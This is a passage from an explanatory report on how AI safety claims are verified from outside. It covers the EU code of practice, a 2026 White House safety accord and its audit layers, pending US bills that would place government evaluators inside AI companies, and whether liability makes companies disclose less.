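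The European code does more for outside verification. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model. It also promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, if they follow certain rules. This promise resembles the "safe harbor" that researchers called for in their 2024 open letter.

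Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

The maker of the invented safety layer only adds a filter to somebody else's model, so neither set of rules for large models would cover it. The AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk uses, including some medical products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those requirements. In the United States, ordinary advertising law is still the main legal check on most small vendors' claims.

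### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord with President Trump. It does include outside verification. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. The company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
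2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

None of these steps involves publishing the auditor's report, so customers might learn only that an audit took place. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

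Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that helped design its controls as its auditor. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the accord does leave these points open.

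The government's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The substantiation rule may also give the accord some indirect force, because a company that advertises that an independent auditor has confirmed its safeguards needs evidence for that claim, as it would for any other claim.

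### Government evaluators inside companies

Of the three major frontier AI bills Congress was considering in early December 2026, only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

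Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

A resident government evaluator would not need the company's money or invitation, which would remove two of the pressures on private evaluators. The evaluator could still depend on the company's staff to find the right records, and a government could pressure its own evaluators for political reasons. None of the bills has become law.

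### Whether liability leads companies to publish less

Legal liability for safety statements could backfire by encouraging companies to say less. A precise claim is easier to disprove, so a cautious lawyer might advise a vendor to replace "blocks 99.9% of harmful outputs" with "designed with your safety in mind", which would leave buyers with less to check. The FTC's request for marketing materials could give lawyers more reason to advise this.

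Research on what companies tell investors gives some support to this worry. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies sued over their disclosures gave investors less information afterwards. But the threat of a lawsuit can also encourage disclosure, since investors may sue over bad news that a company withheld. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues, 2019) found that foreign companies with shares listed in the United States volunteered less information after a 2010 Supreme Court ruling made them harder to sue. Both studies are mainly about financial disclosures, and safety reports may work differently.

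There is little direct evidence from AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, found that large developers' average score for openness had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers had changed their criteria. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so its penalties can't explain most of the fall. Companies can evidently become less open for other reasons, such as competition.

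Lawmakers can make vendors less inclined to stay silent by requiring some disclosures. Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing, and the good-faith exemption protects it if a careful statement turns out to be wrong. Small vendors usually have no such duty to publish, so they are more likely to stay silent. Buyers lose useful information when a vendor with a sound but imperfect test decides that reporting the result isn't worth the risk, though not when a vendor withdraws a number it never had evidence for. A hospital can reduce the loss by asking the vendor for its test result privately, with the limitations written out.
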